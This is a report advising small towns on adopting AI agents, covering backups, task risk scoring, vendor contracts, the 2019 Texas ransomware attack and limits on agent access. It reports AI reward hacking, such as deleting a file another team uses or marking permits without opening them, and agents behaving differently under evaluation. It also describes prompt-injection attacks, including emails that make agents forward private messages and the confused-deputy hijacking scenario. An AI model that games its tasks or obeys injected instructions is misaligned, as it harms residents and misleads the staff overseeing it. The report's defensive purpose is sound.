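| Named owner | One employee who answers for the agent's work and can switch it off, and a deputy |
| A way to work by hand | Clerks have handled a full day's requests without the agent or the permit system |

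Multi-factor authentication usually fails because some logins are left out. A town may protect its staff email but not an old finance program, a contractor's remote connection or the account of a council member who dislikes entering codes. Hamilton lost its insurance claim because multi-factor authentication was "not fully implemented". A town should therefore check which logins still work with a password alone, and repeat the check until there are none.

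The backup test has to cover the specific system the agent will use. Hamilton kept its backups and recovered most of its network, but it permanently lost its permit system. A city can't know whether a backup contains everything the software needs to run until someone restores it. How long the restoration takes also matters, because a town that needs nine days to restore its permit database has to be able to issue permits without it for that long.

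To build the inventory, the two IT staff can export the logins from each system and compare them with the payroll. Suppose they find 140 logins and 95 employees. The 45 extra logins will include service accounts, duplicates, and accounts belonging to contractors and people who left years ago. Attackers use the accounts of former employees, according to NASCIO and Deloitte. If nobody can explain ten of the 45, an agent would add another account that nobody will be watching in two years.

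Larger places find this hard too. The Halifax Auditor General's *HRM IT* (2025) followed up on a 2023 security audit of the Nova Scotia city. Management had carried out 13 of the audit's 16 recommendations but still lacked complete processes for tracking its assets. Those assets include equipment and software as well as accounts, so tracking them is a bigger job than listing logins.

The inventory should also record AI features in software the town already uses. One state security chief told NASCIO and Deloitte that vendors were automatically turning on such features in products state agencies had already bought. A town could therefore get something close to an agent through a routine update, without anyone deciding to adopt one.

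The agent's owner should come from the department whose work it does. In the example town, that means the permit supervisor, who can tell whether an answer about setbacks is right. The IT staff can tell whether the software is running, but probably not whether its advice is correct. The owner should have a deputy because people leave, and the auditor general found that turnover among Hamilton's leaders had delayed its security work.

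A month after the attack, Hamilton was still processing building permits and carrying out inspections, according to the City of Hamilton's *Focus shifts to recovery and rebuilding* (2024), and it delivered most of its services by manual or other means. Relying on an agent can gradually erode staff's ability to work by hand. A clerk who has spent a year approving an agent's drafts may forget parts of the permit checklist, and a new clerk may never learn it. Having staff practice without the agent for a day every few months would reveal the problem while it is still easy to fix.

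### What a two-person office cannot do

In Appendix A of their guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list 18 prerequisites of their own, ten on design and eight on development. Most concern how to build an agent safely, so the appendix doesn't mention backups, account inventories or working by hand. A town needs both lists, but it can meet only about a third of the appendix's items on its own.

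| Who can meet the item | Items in Appendix A |
|---|---|
| The town (6) | Strong authentication; least privilege (only the access the task requires); limits on records, operations and times; a small scope for the agent; existing policies that also apply to it; an incident plan that staff rehearse |
| The vendor (9) | Design that makes deceptive behaviour visible; recognised access frameworks; a sandbox, meaning an environment closed off from other systems; login keys that expire when a job ends; permissions that shrink for each sub-task; secure protocols; integrity checks on messages; two sets of secure-development practices |
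| Neither, for practical purposes (3) | Full understanding of every component; risk management for third-party software; threat modelling |

The town can only partly meet some of the items in the first row. It can keep the agent's scope small, but the same item requires monitoring every component for unexpected behaviour, and the town has nobody on duty for three-quarters of the week. It can rehearse an incident plan, but only with two people and the permit supervisor. For the vendor's nine items, the town can ask for evidence and write the requirements into the contract, but it cannot inspect the software.

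The three remaining items are out of reach for different reasons. Threat modelling means using published catalogues of attack techniques to work methodically through the ways an attacker could misuse a system. Neither of the IT staff is likely to have the training for this. They could still spend an hour with the permit supervisor asking what would happen if a deck drawing contained a hostile instruction, and that would catch the most obvious problems.

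Managing third-party risk is difficult because an agent vendor may rely on another company's language model, a third company's servers and hundreds of free software packages. A town can ask the vendor for a list of these, but it cannot judge most of them.

Under the appendix, organisations should also use only components that their owner "fully understands". It is more useful to apply this to the outside effects and processes that a component may trigger, which the rest of the item covers. Read literally, the item would rule out every agent, because nobody fully understands a commercial language model, including its makers. But the permit supervisor can learn which systems the agent touches and what it can set off in them. If nobody can draw that on one sheet of paper, the agent has too many connections for this town.

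### Ranking the tasks

A town that meets the five conditions still has to choose a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A small town has no data on likelihood before it has tested anything. It can instead ask who writes the text that the agent will read, because strangers' text brings most of the risk of prompt injection. Adding the sensitivity of the data gives four questions, each with a score from 1 to 3:

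- Harm if wrong: 1 for an annoyance, 2 for a cost or delay, 3 for lost money, lost help or danger.
- Difficulty of undoing it: 1 if a clerk can fix it in minutes, 2 if someone has to trace what happened, 3 if nobody can reliably reverse it.
- Data sensitivity: 1 for public or routine details, 2 for ordinary personal files, 3 for bank, health or income records.
- Outside text: 1 if only staff write it, 2 if outsiders contribute some of it under staff supervision, 3 if anyone can send it.

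The table gives the scores for six tasks the example town might consider. The scores are judgements, and another town could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Task | Harm | Undoing | Data | Outside text | Total | Simpler change to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public council meetings for the clerk to edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Publish the votes and the recording |
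| Sort service requests | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Put a menu of categories on the web form |
| Draft permit replies for a clerk to send | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Add the missing questions to the application |
| Change the status of permit files | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Have the clerk change it when sending the reply |
| Screen applications for help with water bills | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 | Accept proof that another aid programme has approved the household |
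| Pay vendors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Pay on fixed dates, with fewer separate invoices |

Meeting summaries come first because the meeting is public and the clerk who attended it will notice most errors. A resident could read out an instruction aimed at the software during public comment, but it could only spoil a draft. A closed session about a lawsuit or a personnel matter would score much higher on data sensitivity, and the town should not use the tool there.

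Sorting requests scores low on undoing because a clerk can move a misfiled pothole report to the right queue in seconds, although the delay it has already caused can't be undone. If residents use the same form to report fallen power lines, the harm score becomes 3. The town can lower it again by having ordinary software send any message containing words such as "wire" or "gas" straight to a person before the agent reads it. This filter will produce false alarms and miss some badly worded emergencies, so the form should also tell people to phone in an emergency.

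Vendor payments have the top score on every question. Invoices come from outside, and a fake one that asks the town to use a new bank account is an ordinary fraud that needs no AI. An agent that can both read the invoice and release the money removes the clerk who might have phoned the vendor to check. Comparing invoices with purchase orders and listing the mismatches is a separate task that scores much lower, and the town could still use an agent for it, provided that the agent has no access to payments.

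Adding up the scores can hide a serious danger. Suppose the town considers an agent that deletes records the town is no longer legally required to keep. The agent reads only staff text (1) and routine files (1), but a wrong deletion does serious harm (3) and may be permanent (3). The total is 8, the same as for drafting permit replies, but the deletion task is clearly riskier. The town should therefore require a person to make the final decision and carry it out whenever a task scores 3 on harm or on undoing, whatever the total.

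Under that rule, the water-bill task also stays with a person. The agent might check applications for missing documents and draft reminders about them. It should not decide who qualifies or rank applications by merit, because a tired official may simply follow the ranking.

### Simplifying the process instead

The table's last column is included because the cheapest option is often to eliminate the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since doing so may carry less risk than using an agent. This may be the most valuable advice in the document for a small town, but it is easy to miss in a long text about securing AI.

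If half of the example town's deck applications leave out the distance to the property line, the problem is the form. A required box labelled "distance from deck to property line, in feet" would prevent most of the emails asking for it, and a clerk could add it in an afternoon. The box also avoids the risk of an AI agent following hidden instructions, and applicants can still fill it in during an outage if the town also prints the form.

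Simplifying a form has limits. Some residents will still enter a wrong number, and others will ask questions that no form anticipates. State law may fix the form's wording or require a particular step. Someone also has to find out which questions prompt the most emails, though reading the last 100 would take only a few hours. If 60 of them concern the same three omissions, the town should fix the form before deciding whether the other 40 justify an agent, so that it doesn't pay a vendor every year to handle questions a better form would prevent.

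### Wait or adopt

Advocates of waiting and advocates of adoption agree on more than they seem to. Few advocates of adoption want an agent to pay a small town's bills unsupervised, and the Five Eyes agencies behind the guidance accept agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about what a town should do when it lacks some of the basics and residents are already waiting too long.

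The first reason for caution is limited staff time. While a city's two IT staff are connecting an agent, they can't be finishing multi-factor authentication or testing a backup. Hamilton didn't finish rolling out multi-factor authentication despite a written warning and a request from its insurer. A new project with a vendor, a launch date and an enthusiastic mayor would probably have delayed that work further.

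Testing gives a town only limited assurance about how an agent will behave. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the result of a security evaluation, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. They therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may act unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience and reversibility over efficiency. A town is less able than a large company to absorb unexpected behaviour because it has fewer people to investigate it. It also has a heavier duty in one respect, since a resident who gets a bad answer about a permit can't take her application elsewhere.

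A town also seems to lose little by waiting, because other towns will publish their mistakes and products will improve. A more capable model may write better permit letters, but the town will still need a working backup, so the preparation will be useful whichever product it eventually buys.

The case for adoption starts with the residents who are waiting now. A small town often can't hire another clerk at any salary it can afford, so without an agent, their emails may go unanswered. *Between Hype and Reality* (Chu 2026, with Alicia Rouault) argues that more people than ever are losing critical services they still qualify for because they missed an administrative step. An agent that flagged a missing document on the day it was due could keep some of them enrolled. Data-Smart also presents agents as a way to free public employees for work that needs their experience, which would most help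 a clerk who covers three jobs.

Advocates can also point out that a town cannot avoid AI entirely. Employees already use personal accounts for town work, as Silva and colleagues found in Pennsylvania, and vendors switch on new features without asking. A ban may only push that use out of the town's sight, while an approved tool with limited access at least leaves records. Staff also make mistakes without AI. A tired clerk can lose an attachment or give two neighbours different answers, and nobody counts these errors because they don't come from a product the town bought.

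The best argument against telling cities to "wait until the basics hold" is that the wait may be permanent for small towns. Hamilton had not met that condition three years after its audit, with far more staff than a small town has, and no two-person office will ever meet all 18 items in Appendix A. Under that standard, only large cities would get the benefits.

Neither those who favour adoption nor those who favour waiting have measured the harm they fear. Data-Smart describes a vision but gives no figures on how delay affects residents, and Hamilton's costs came from ransomware rather than a badly run agent. Chu and Rouault favour using AI, but they caution that its progress in city hall is limited by the strength of the workers and operations that support it. Their caution supports waiting in towns that don't yet have sound operations and adoption in those that do.

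The argument for adoption is also most persuasive for the riskiest tasks. A week's delay does little harm to someone who wants to build a deck, but it may seriously harm a family about to lose its water. Yet help with water bills scores 11 in the ranking, because wrongly refusing that help would hurt the same family. For such tasks, it makes more sense for a city to start by requiring fewer documents and extending deadlines than by deploying an agent.

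On balance, a town should not connect an agent to its records until it meets the five conditions. They are much less demanding than Appendix A, and most take staff time more than money. Meanwhile, the town can use an approved drafting tool with no login to other systems for tasks such as summarising public meetings. That gives staff an alternative to their personal accounts and adds little for an attacker to take over. A town that can't meet the conditions by itself should look for outside help before looking for a vendor.

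### The facts that would decide it

In about two weeks, a town's staff can collect a few facts that would settle much of the dispute for that town. The most important is which steps take the most time. If a deck permit takes 30 days and the application waits 25 days for the town's only inspector, faster emails will hardly help. If it waits 20 days for someone to notice a missing measurement, a better form or an agent could make a large difference.

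The time it takes to check a draft comes next. Suppose the example town answers ten permit emails each working day, or 200 in four weeks, and a clerk needs 12 minutes to write each reply. One draft in 20 contains an error that the clerk misses and that later takes an hour to fix. The IT staff spend two hours a week maintaining the agent. These figures are invented, but a town can replace them with its own.

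| Staff hours over four weeks | If checking a draft takes 4 minutes | If checking a draft takes 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing every reply by hand | 40 | 40 |
| Checking the agent's drafts | 13 | 27 |
| Correcting ten missed errors | 10 | 10 |
| Looking after the agent | 8 | 8 |
| Hours saved or lost | 9 saved | 5 lost |

If checking each draft takes four minutes longer, a modest gain in staff time becomes a loss. The town should therefore time a clerk as she checks 20 drafts against the actual files. A vendor's demonstration will show only how quickly the agent writes, which hardly affects the result. If the clerk takes only a minute per draft, she is probably not opening the files and will miss more errors. The calculation leaves out the licence fee and any benefit to residents from faster answers. A town might accept a small loss of staff time if replies came in one day instead of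 ten.

The town should also ask employees, without threatening to punish them, whether they already paste residents' emails into personal AI accounts. If many do, waiting is riskier than it looks, so the town should provide an approved drafting tool soon. If hardly any do, it can take its time.

The remaining facts are the date of the last successful restore from backup and the number of logins that still need only a password. If the example town restored its permit database last month and has three such logins left, it can add a second factor to them within days and then try the agent on sorting requests. If nobody can remember a restore and the insurer's questionnaire is still unanswered, the town is as unprepared as Hamilton was in 2023 and should wait to use the agent.

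## Buying an agent and keeping the vendor accountable

A town that meets the five conditions can start looking for a product, but it will seldom deal directly with the company that built the language model. Several firms usually stand in between. Each controls something the town cannot inspect, and the town normally signs a contract with only one.

### Who supplies a municipal agent

Suppose the example town buys its agent through a reseller that already has a purchasing contract with the state. An application vendor, a firm that writes software for permit offices, makes the agent. The vendor rents computers from a cloud host and pays a model developer each time the agent calls the developer's language model.

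| Company | What it controls | What the town cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The price, the renewal date and the paperwork | The terms it has accepted from the application vendor |
| Application vendor | The agent's instructions, its tools and the choice of model | The full instructions, and which model is answering today |
| Cloud host | The computers that run the agent and store its records | Which of the host's staff can reach those records |
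| Model developer | The model and its updates | The training data, and when a version will change or disappear |

The application vendor matters most, because it chooses the model and connects it to the town's systems. Suppose the agent tells a resident that a deck may stand three feet from the property line when the town requires ten. The vendor may blame the model, while the model's developer may blame the vendor's instructions. The town can't tell who is right without a record of what the vendor's software sent to the model.

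Large cities often have a shorter chain of vendors. Axios' *Google revamps AI playbook for mayors* reports that nearly 30,000 San Francisco city employees use Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology. San Francisco still relies on a second company for the model, but with that many users it can expect Microsoft to answer its questions. A town of 15,000 can't count on getting answers from anyone in the table.

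### How a town becomes dependent

Dependence on a vendor is easiest to measure in price. In the better case from earlier, the agent saves the example town nine staff hours every four weeks, or 117 hours a year. If an hour costs the town $40, the saving is worth about $4,700. The town comes out ahead if the licence costs $3,000 a year, but loses money if it renews at $6,000. By then the clerks may be out of practice at writing the replies themselves, so the town may pay anyway. Axios notes that Anthropic has offered government partners access to Claude for $1, but a buyer can't predict the third year's price from that offer.

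Dependence on the vendor's data format grows more slowly. After two years, the vendor's system holds the clerks' corrections, the town's categories for service requests, the history of every permit file the agent changed, and the old and new values a clerk needs to reverse bad changes. If only the vendor's product can read these records, the town must pay to convert them or lose them when it leaves the vendor.

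The model behind an agent can also change without any action by the town. The permit supervisor might check 100 drafts in March and approve the agent. In June, the vendor might switch to a cheaper model, or the model's developer might retire the old one. The screen would look the same, but the March results would apply to a different model from the one in use.

When a vendor turns on AI features in software the town already owns, they are covered by a contract signed years ago that probably has no terms on training data or model changes. The best chance to add those terms is when the contract comes up for renewal, as the permit system's will. In the meantime, IT staff should read the release notes and keep new AI features off until someone has reviewed them.

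A town can do something about each of these problems by itself, but it has much less control when a provider's failure affects all its customers at once.

### Texas, August 2019

In August 2019, attackers reached 23 Texas local governments at once through one company, TSM Consulting Services. TSM was a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs its clients' computers and networks. Small towns hire such firms because, as Keene mayor Gary Heinrich said in a radio interview, "We don't have a staff big enough to have IT in-house" (quoted in CRN's *Texas Towns Back One Week After Ransomware Hit, Officials Said*).

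The first sign of the attack was a call to TSM's president, Richard Myers, at about 2 a.m. on Friday, August 16, about a client's unresponsive server. The Associated Press' *New details emerge about 2019 ransomware attack that disrupted 23 Texas communities* reports that Myers saw an intruder trying to install something remotely and restarted the machine. The client, a police department, then called back to report a ransom note on a laptop. After reviewing thousands of pages of documents, the Associated Press found that the attackers had broken into TSM, then used screen-sharing and remote-administration software to take over its clients' networks. ProPublica's *The New Target That Enables Ransomware Hackers to Paralyze Dozens of Towns* reports that the FBI confirmed the ransomware struck the towns through TSM. The Justice Department later charged a Russian national, Yevgeniy Polyanin, over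 the attacks.

How the attackers got into TSM's software is less clear. CRN's *MSP At Center Of Texas Ransomware Hit* identifies the software as ConnectWise Control, in a version that ran on a customer's own computers. ConnectWise said it had no access to the logs of such installations and could not explain the intrusion. Myers would neither confirm nor dispute ConnectWise's account. He acknowledged that multi-factor authentication had not been on for all users, but wasn't sure it would have made a difference. Although this supply chain had only two companies, neither gave the towns a public explanation of the intrusion.

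*Statement Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security* (Crawford, 2020) describes hour by hour how Texas responded to a cyberattack on its local governments. Amanda Crawford directed the state's technology agency, the Texas Department of Information Resources, which heard at 8:36 a.m. that eight local governments were under attack. Eleven more reports arrived over the next two hours. At about 10:30 the agency learned that one town had lost the system that controlled its water supply. Shortly after 11:00 the governor made the state's first disaster declaration for a cyber event. The emergency operations centre was fully active by noon, and at 2:30 p.m. it held a call with every government that might be affected.

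The attackers had encrypted TSM's customer list, so state officials had to phone around to find out who those governments were. One place said it had not been hit, then corrected itself days later. Technology managers in towns that escaped complained that nobody would tell them which company the ransomware had come from, so they couldn't check their own systems.

Crawford testified that responders had visited every victim by Sunday evening. Her agency's later account, *Texas-Sized Attack Gets Texas-Sized Response* (Texas Department of Information Resources, 2020), gives the date as Tuesday, August 20, which is still fast given that one team travelled more than ten hours to its site. According to both accounts, the state finished its work at every site by August 23. Nobody paid the $2.5 million ransom, and the state's response cost about a tenth of that.

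Those figures exclude what the towns spent and lost. Borger, with fewer than 13,000 residents, is close in size to the example town. The attackers infected all of its servers and about 60% of the first 85 computers staff inspected. Borger had paid for remote backups and happened to have a new server waiting to be installed, so most services were back by Wednesday evening. But it recovered only about 80% of its data, bought $44,000 worth of computers and took on about $30,000 a year in extra backup costs. The police in Graham lost hundreds of body-camera videos.

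Texas did well mainly because it had prepared. The legislature had ordered a statewide incident plan in 2017, and the agencies had rehearsed it. The state had also negotiated an emergency-response contract that local governments could use without paying a retainer. Without these arrangements, a town would have had to find help on a Friday morning, while its provider's other customers were also looking for it.

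The most practical lesson for a small buyer comes from the city of Kaufman. Attackers had already hit it in November 2018, while it was a TSM client. The city then strengthened its backups through a different company, and the August 2019 attack took its systems down for only 24 hours. Its police department, which used other software, lost months of dashcam footage. A town should likewise keep its backups with a different firm from the one that holds its administrator logins, and an agent vendor should have no access to those backups.

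### Which model is inside

The application vendor's choice of model can change how honestly an agent works. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of "reward hacking", or cheating to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

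Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the score or the literal request but defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary to get the job done. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In a permit office, an agent told to clear the queue might mark every application "waiting for applicant" without opening the drawings, and the queue would look clear until residents started calling.

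The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and the company's models span most of the range of results. If a vendor switched the example town's agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, perhaps to save money, the cheating rate on this test would rise almost eightfold, and the clerks would see no change on their screens. The contract should therefore name the model and its version.

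Small differences between models' scores mean little because the estimates are imprecise. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, but Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A town therefore has no reason to pay more for a model that scores a point or two better, though it has good reason to refuse one that cheats in half the runs.

These rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat in the town's own work. The example town's agent drafts 200 replies in four weeks, and a rate of 62.8% does not mean that about 126 of them will be dishonest. Gray Swan's scenarios have to contain a shortcut, and many permit emails offer none. An agent's instructions and tools also affect its behavior, and Gray Swan did not test this vendor's product. An agent that never cheats may still make mistakes, such as getting the setback rule wrong.

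A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model resists hostile instructions in a resident's attachment. Gray Swan tests prompt injection separately, and models rank differently on that test. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently with 15 attempts allowed. For an agent that reads mail from strangers, the prompt injection test is at least as relevant as the cheating test that made the headlines.

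Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A town can use the published rankings to reject the worst models, but it still has to test the finished agent on its own permit questions.

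### The contract, clause by clause

The table sets out seven clauses for the example town. The hours and days are suggestions, and a town attorney will need to fit the wording to state law.

| Clause | What to ask for | Weaker terms to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | The vendor and its suppliers use the town's records only to run the service, never to train models | Use of the records "to improve our products" |
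| Model changes | A named model and version, 30 days' written notice of any change, and a right to leave without penalty | A notice on the vendor's website after the change |
| Logs | Free downloads of every action the agent took, with old and new values | Summaries on request |
| Incident notice | A phone call within two hours of discovering an attack and a written report within 24 | Notice "without undue delay" |
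| Testing | The town, or a tester it hires, may try the agent with invented residents and hostile attachments | A ban on probing the product |
| Liability | The vendor pays for investigation, restoration and notices to residents if it or a supplier is at fault, and carries insurance for this | A cap at one year's fees |
| Exit | All data back in a common format within 30 days, then written proof of deletion | Export at the vendor's hourly rate |

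The most important part of the data clause is its coverage of the vendor's suppliers. An application for a deck permit contains a name, an address and a drawing of someone's home. The vendor may keep its own promise not to train on this data but send it to a model developer whose terms allow training. The town should ask for both companies' terms.

Thirty days' notice of a model change gives the permit supervisor time to rerun her test emails. Vendors can reasonably object that an urgent security fix can't wait a month, so the clause can allow those fixes immediately if the vendor tells the town the same day.

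ConnectWise could not see the Texas logs, which shows why a contract should specify who holds the agent's records. Ideally, the town automatically downloads a copy and keeps it where the vendor can't access it, because an attacker who takes over the vendor's systems may also delete the logs stored there. Some of these records may also be subject to public records law.

The Texas attack suggests asking vendors to report incidents within hours rather than days. Myers got his first call at about 2 a.m., and more than six and a half hours passed before the state's technology agency heard about the attack. Even a two-hour deadline might have been too late for some towns, since the attackers were already encrypting files, and a 24-hour deadline would have been useless for containing the damage. The vendor also needs a phone number for the town that someone answers at night, which in a town with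 two IT staff is probably the police dispatcher's. It should store its list of customer contacts outside its own network, because TSM's list was on its network and was no help during the attack.

A small town can also base its incident and security terms on the advice that Nancy Rainosek, the Texas security chief, gave managed service providers after the attack. Her recommendations, listed by MSSP Alert, include using two-factor authentication on remote-administration tools and accepting logins to remote-access software only from inside the provider's own network. The town can ask for both in writing without understanding how the vendor sets them up.

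Giving the town a right to test the agent places little burden on the vendor. Without that right, town staff might break the terms of service if they send the agent a hostile attachment to test it. If the vendor refuses, the town can ask for a trial period with made-up records instead.

A small contract is weakest on liability. Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes at about a year's fees. For the example town that would be $3,000, or about 7% of what Borger spent on new computers alone. Even a generous clause does little good if the vendor can't pay. ProPublica describes an Oregon firm that managed dental clinics' computers. Nineteen days after ransomware reached its clients, the firm announced that it was closing. After a separate attack, another provider left each of its 200 clients to decide whether to pay about $10,000. A town should therefore ask the vendor for a current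 insurance certificate and check that the policy covers claims from customers.

The exit clause should let the town itself cancel the agent's digital keys on the day it decides to leave. It should also limit price increases at renewal. The town can test the clause in the first month by requesting a full export and checking whether a clerk can open the files.

A town that pays $3,000 a year will not get every contract term it asks for. It should hold out for the terms on data use, logs and exit, because it can't make up for their absence later, and it should walk away from a vendor that won't name its model. It will probably have to accept weaker liability terms than it wants and check its own insurance.

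### The GovAI Coalition's templates

A two-person office can draft these clauses from templates shared by the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that also shares AI policies. The coalition began in 2023, after San José asked companies about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting that November. By the following March there were more than 150, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) co-written by a San José employee. St. Paul, Minnesota, now has a seat on the coalition's board.

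The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form that the vendor fills in during the purchase. It covers what the system does, what field it is for and what data it was trained on. It also covers every configuration option and default setting, which should show whether an agent can send email or change records before anyone adjusts it.

The FactSheet is useful before the sale, but it protects the town less than the seven clauses do afterwards. It describes a product on one day, so a model change can make it out of date, and it doesn't oblige anyone to phone at 2 a.m. or return the town's data. Those promises belong in the Vendor Agreement, which the GovAI Coalition lists among its updated templates. The town should check that agreement against the table and make sure that each clause gives a specific number of hours or days and names a file format.

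Under the coalition's model policy, Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, the purchasing office requires vendors to complete the FactSheet and contractors to comply with a legal addendum. A violation by an outside party may count as a breach of contract. A small town can get much of the same effect by attaching the completed FactSheet to the contract, along with the vendor's promise to keep it current, so that a false answer has consequences. The policy also assigns work to a chief information officer, a security officer, an AI officer and a privacy officer "or equivalent". In the example town, the equivalents are two IT staff and the permit supervisor.

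There is little public evidence that vendors accept these terms. An early version of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, told vendors that their answers would go into a registry and might become public. A completed FactSheet shows that a vendor will describe its product, which is much easier than accepting liability or a deadline for incident notice. The coalition's growing membership shows demand from governments, which organised because vendors were reluctant. A town can gather better evidence by asking the vendor for a completed FactSheet and a signed agreement with another public customer. If the vendor has neither, the town should expect a longer negotiation.

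Under the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, staff first get approval for the proposed use, then assess the vendor's system, and use the results to set contract requirements. This order makes a town less likely to choose which task to automate based on a good sales demonstration.

### Shared contracts, free guides and building in-house

Buying jointly with other governments is the most promising way for a small town to get better terms. If 30 towns each pay $3,000 a year, they can negotiate a $90,000 annual contract together and need only one attorney who understands the subject. Texas runs a cooperative purchasing programme that eligible governments across the country can use, and Crawford told senators that it offers steep discounts without a lengthy procurement process. The state's emergency-response contract included guaranteed response times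 and contractors who had already passed background checks, which no small town could have arranged alone.

Buying this quickly can skip the review of terms that happens during a longer procurement. A cooperative contract may offer a good price for software but include nothing about models, logs or training data, particularly if it was written before agents were on sale. It can also steer many neighbouring towns to one vendor, which recreates the conditions of the Texas attack. A town should use such a contract when it can add the seven clauses, and ask the lead agency to negotiate them for everyone at the next renewal.

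Free guides from vendors need more caution. Google issued an updated "Mayors AI Playbook" with the US Conference of Mayors that covers governance, procurement and staffing, and suggests uses such as translation, call centres and document review. Axios described the project as "customer acquisition", since a mayor who adopts AI also tends to buy cloud computing, security and years of support. Tom Cochran, who heads the conference, urged mayors to "just start". That is fair advice for summarising public meetings, but it is bad advice for connecting an agent to permit records before anyone has tested a backup. The playbook may be a good source of ideas, but a town shouldn't take its contract terms from a company that hopes to sell to it.

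A city can also do without an application vendor. Staff in Kamloops, British Columbia, built their own chatbot, and the city is considering whether it could sell it to other municipalities (Landry, 2026, *Kamloops city staff build their own AI chatbot*). A city that builds its own system writes the instructions, keeps the logs and decides when to change models. It usually still depends on a developer for the model, but it could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. Nobody could then change the model without the city's knowledge, but the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

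If the example town built its own agent, one of its two IT staff would have to program it, test it and support it at night, and the project might end if that person resigned. Buying from a city like Kamloops could be a better choice, because another local government knows the work and has less reason to lock in its customers. But the town would still need the seven clauses, and Kamloops would need staff to take support calls overnight.

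## Limiting what the agent can read and do

A contract mostly helps a town after something has gone wrong. Restricting the agent's login and tools limits how much can go wrong, and two IT staff can do much of that themselves.

### Why a city's agent is exposed

A company can tell its agent to ignore mail from strangers, but a permit office has to accept emails, forms and plans from anyone, and its agent has to read them to be useful. The office also publishes its address, forms and procedures, so an outsider can learn a lot about how it handles an application.

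Being small gives a local government little protection from attack. In a September 2026 safety report on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a target, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

Prompt injection does the most harm when an agent can read text from outsiders, open private data and take actions. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, it forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attack works only because the agent can read the email, open the other messages and send mail.

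Removing any one of three things limits the damage an agent can do: its access to private data, its ability to act without review, or its exposure to outside text. If the example town's agent can open only pothole reports to sort them, a hostile report may end up in the wrong queue, but the agent has no private data to leak. If the agent can read permit files but only write drafts, a clerk has a chance to stop a bad one. Outside text is the hardest to remove because the agent's job is to read it, but the town can reduce it by replacing some free-text boxes on its forms with menus.

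Opening a web page counts as an action, just as sending email or changing records does. An agent that can open any web page can leak data by including it in the address it requests, even if it changes nothing in the town's files. The town should therefore block unrestricted web access as well as sending email.

### The procurement agent and the confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an invented organisation whose agent handles purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all of the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers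 no alerts, and in the logs it looks like a trusted agent's usual work.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its access. It is like a caretaker with a master key who opens the records room for a stranger with a convincing story. Ordinary access checks don't stop this because they check only whether the agent has permission, not whose request it is carrying out.

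The example town could repeat the organisation's mistake on a smaller scale. It might add a seemingly harmless calendar tool so that the agent can suggest inspection dates. If the agent can also read every permit file, whoever controls the calendar tool may be able to reach those files too. The town should review all of the agent's permissions whenever it adds a tool.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email from an outsider could cause Copilot to leak material from the recipient's files and messages, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

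### How often agents resist

A town has to worry more about permissions because models do not always ignore hostile text. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, when *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported that participants in public contests had broken all 50 agents, with about one policy violation in every 25 chats.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and met the test's rules on concealing it. About one in 31 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least sometimes. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger emailing a permit office can't. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre helped publish the results, calls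 this kind of attack "agent hijacking".

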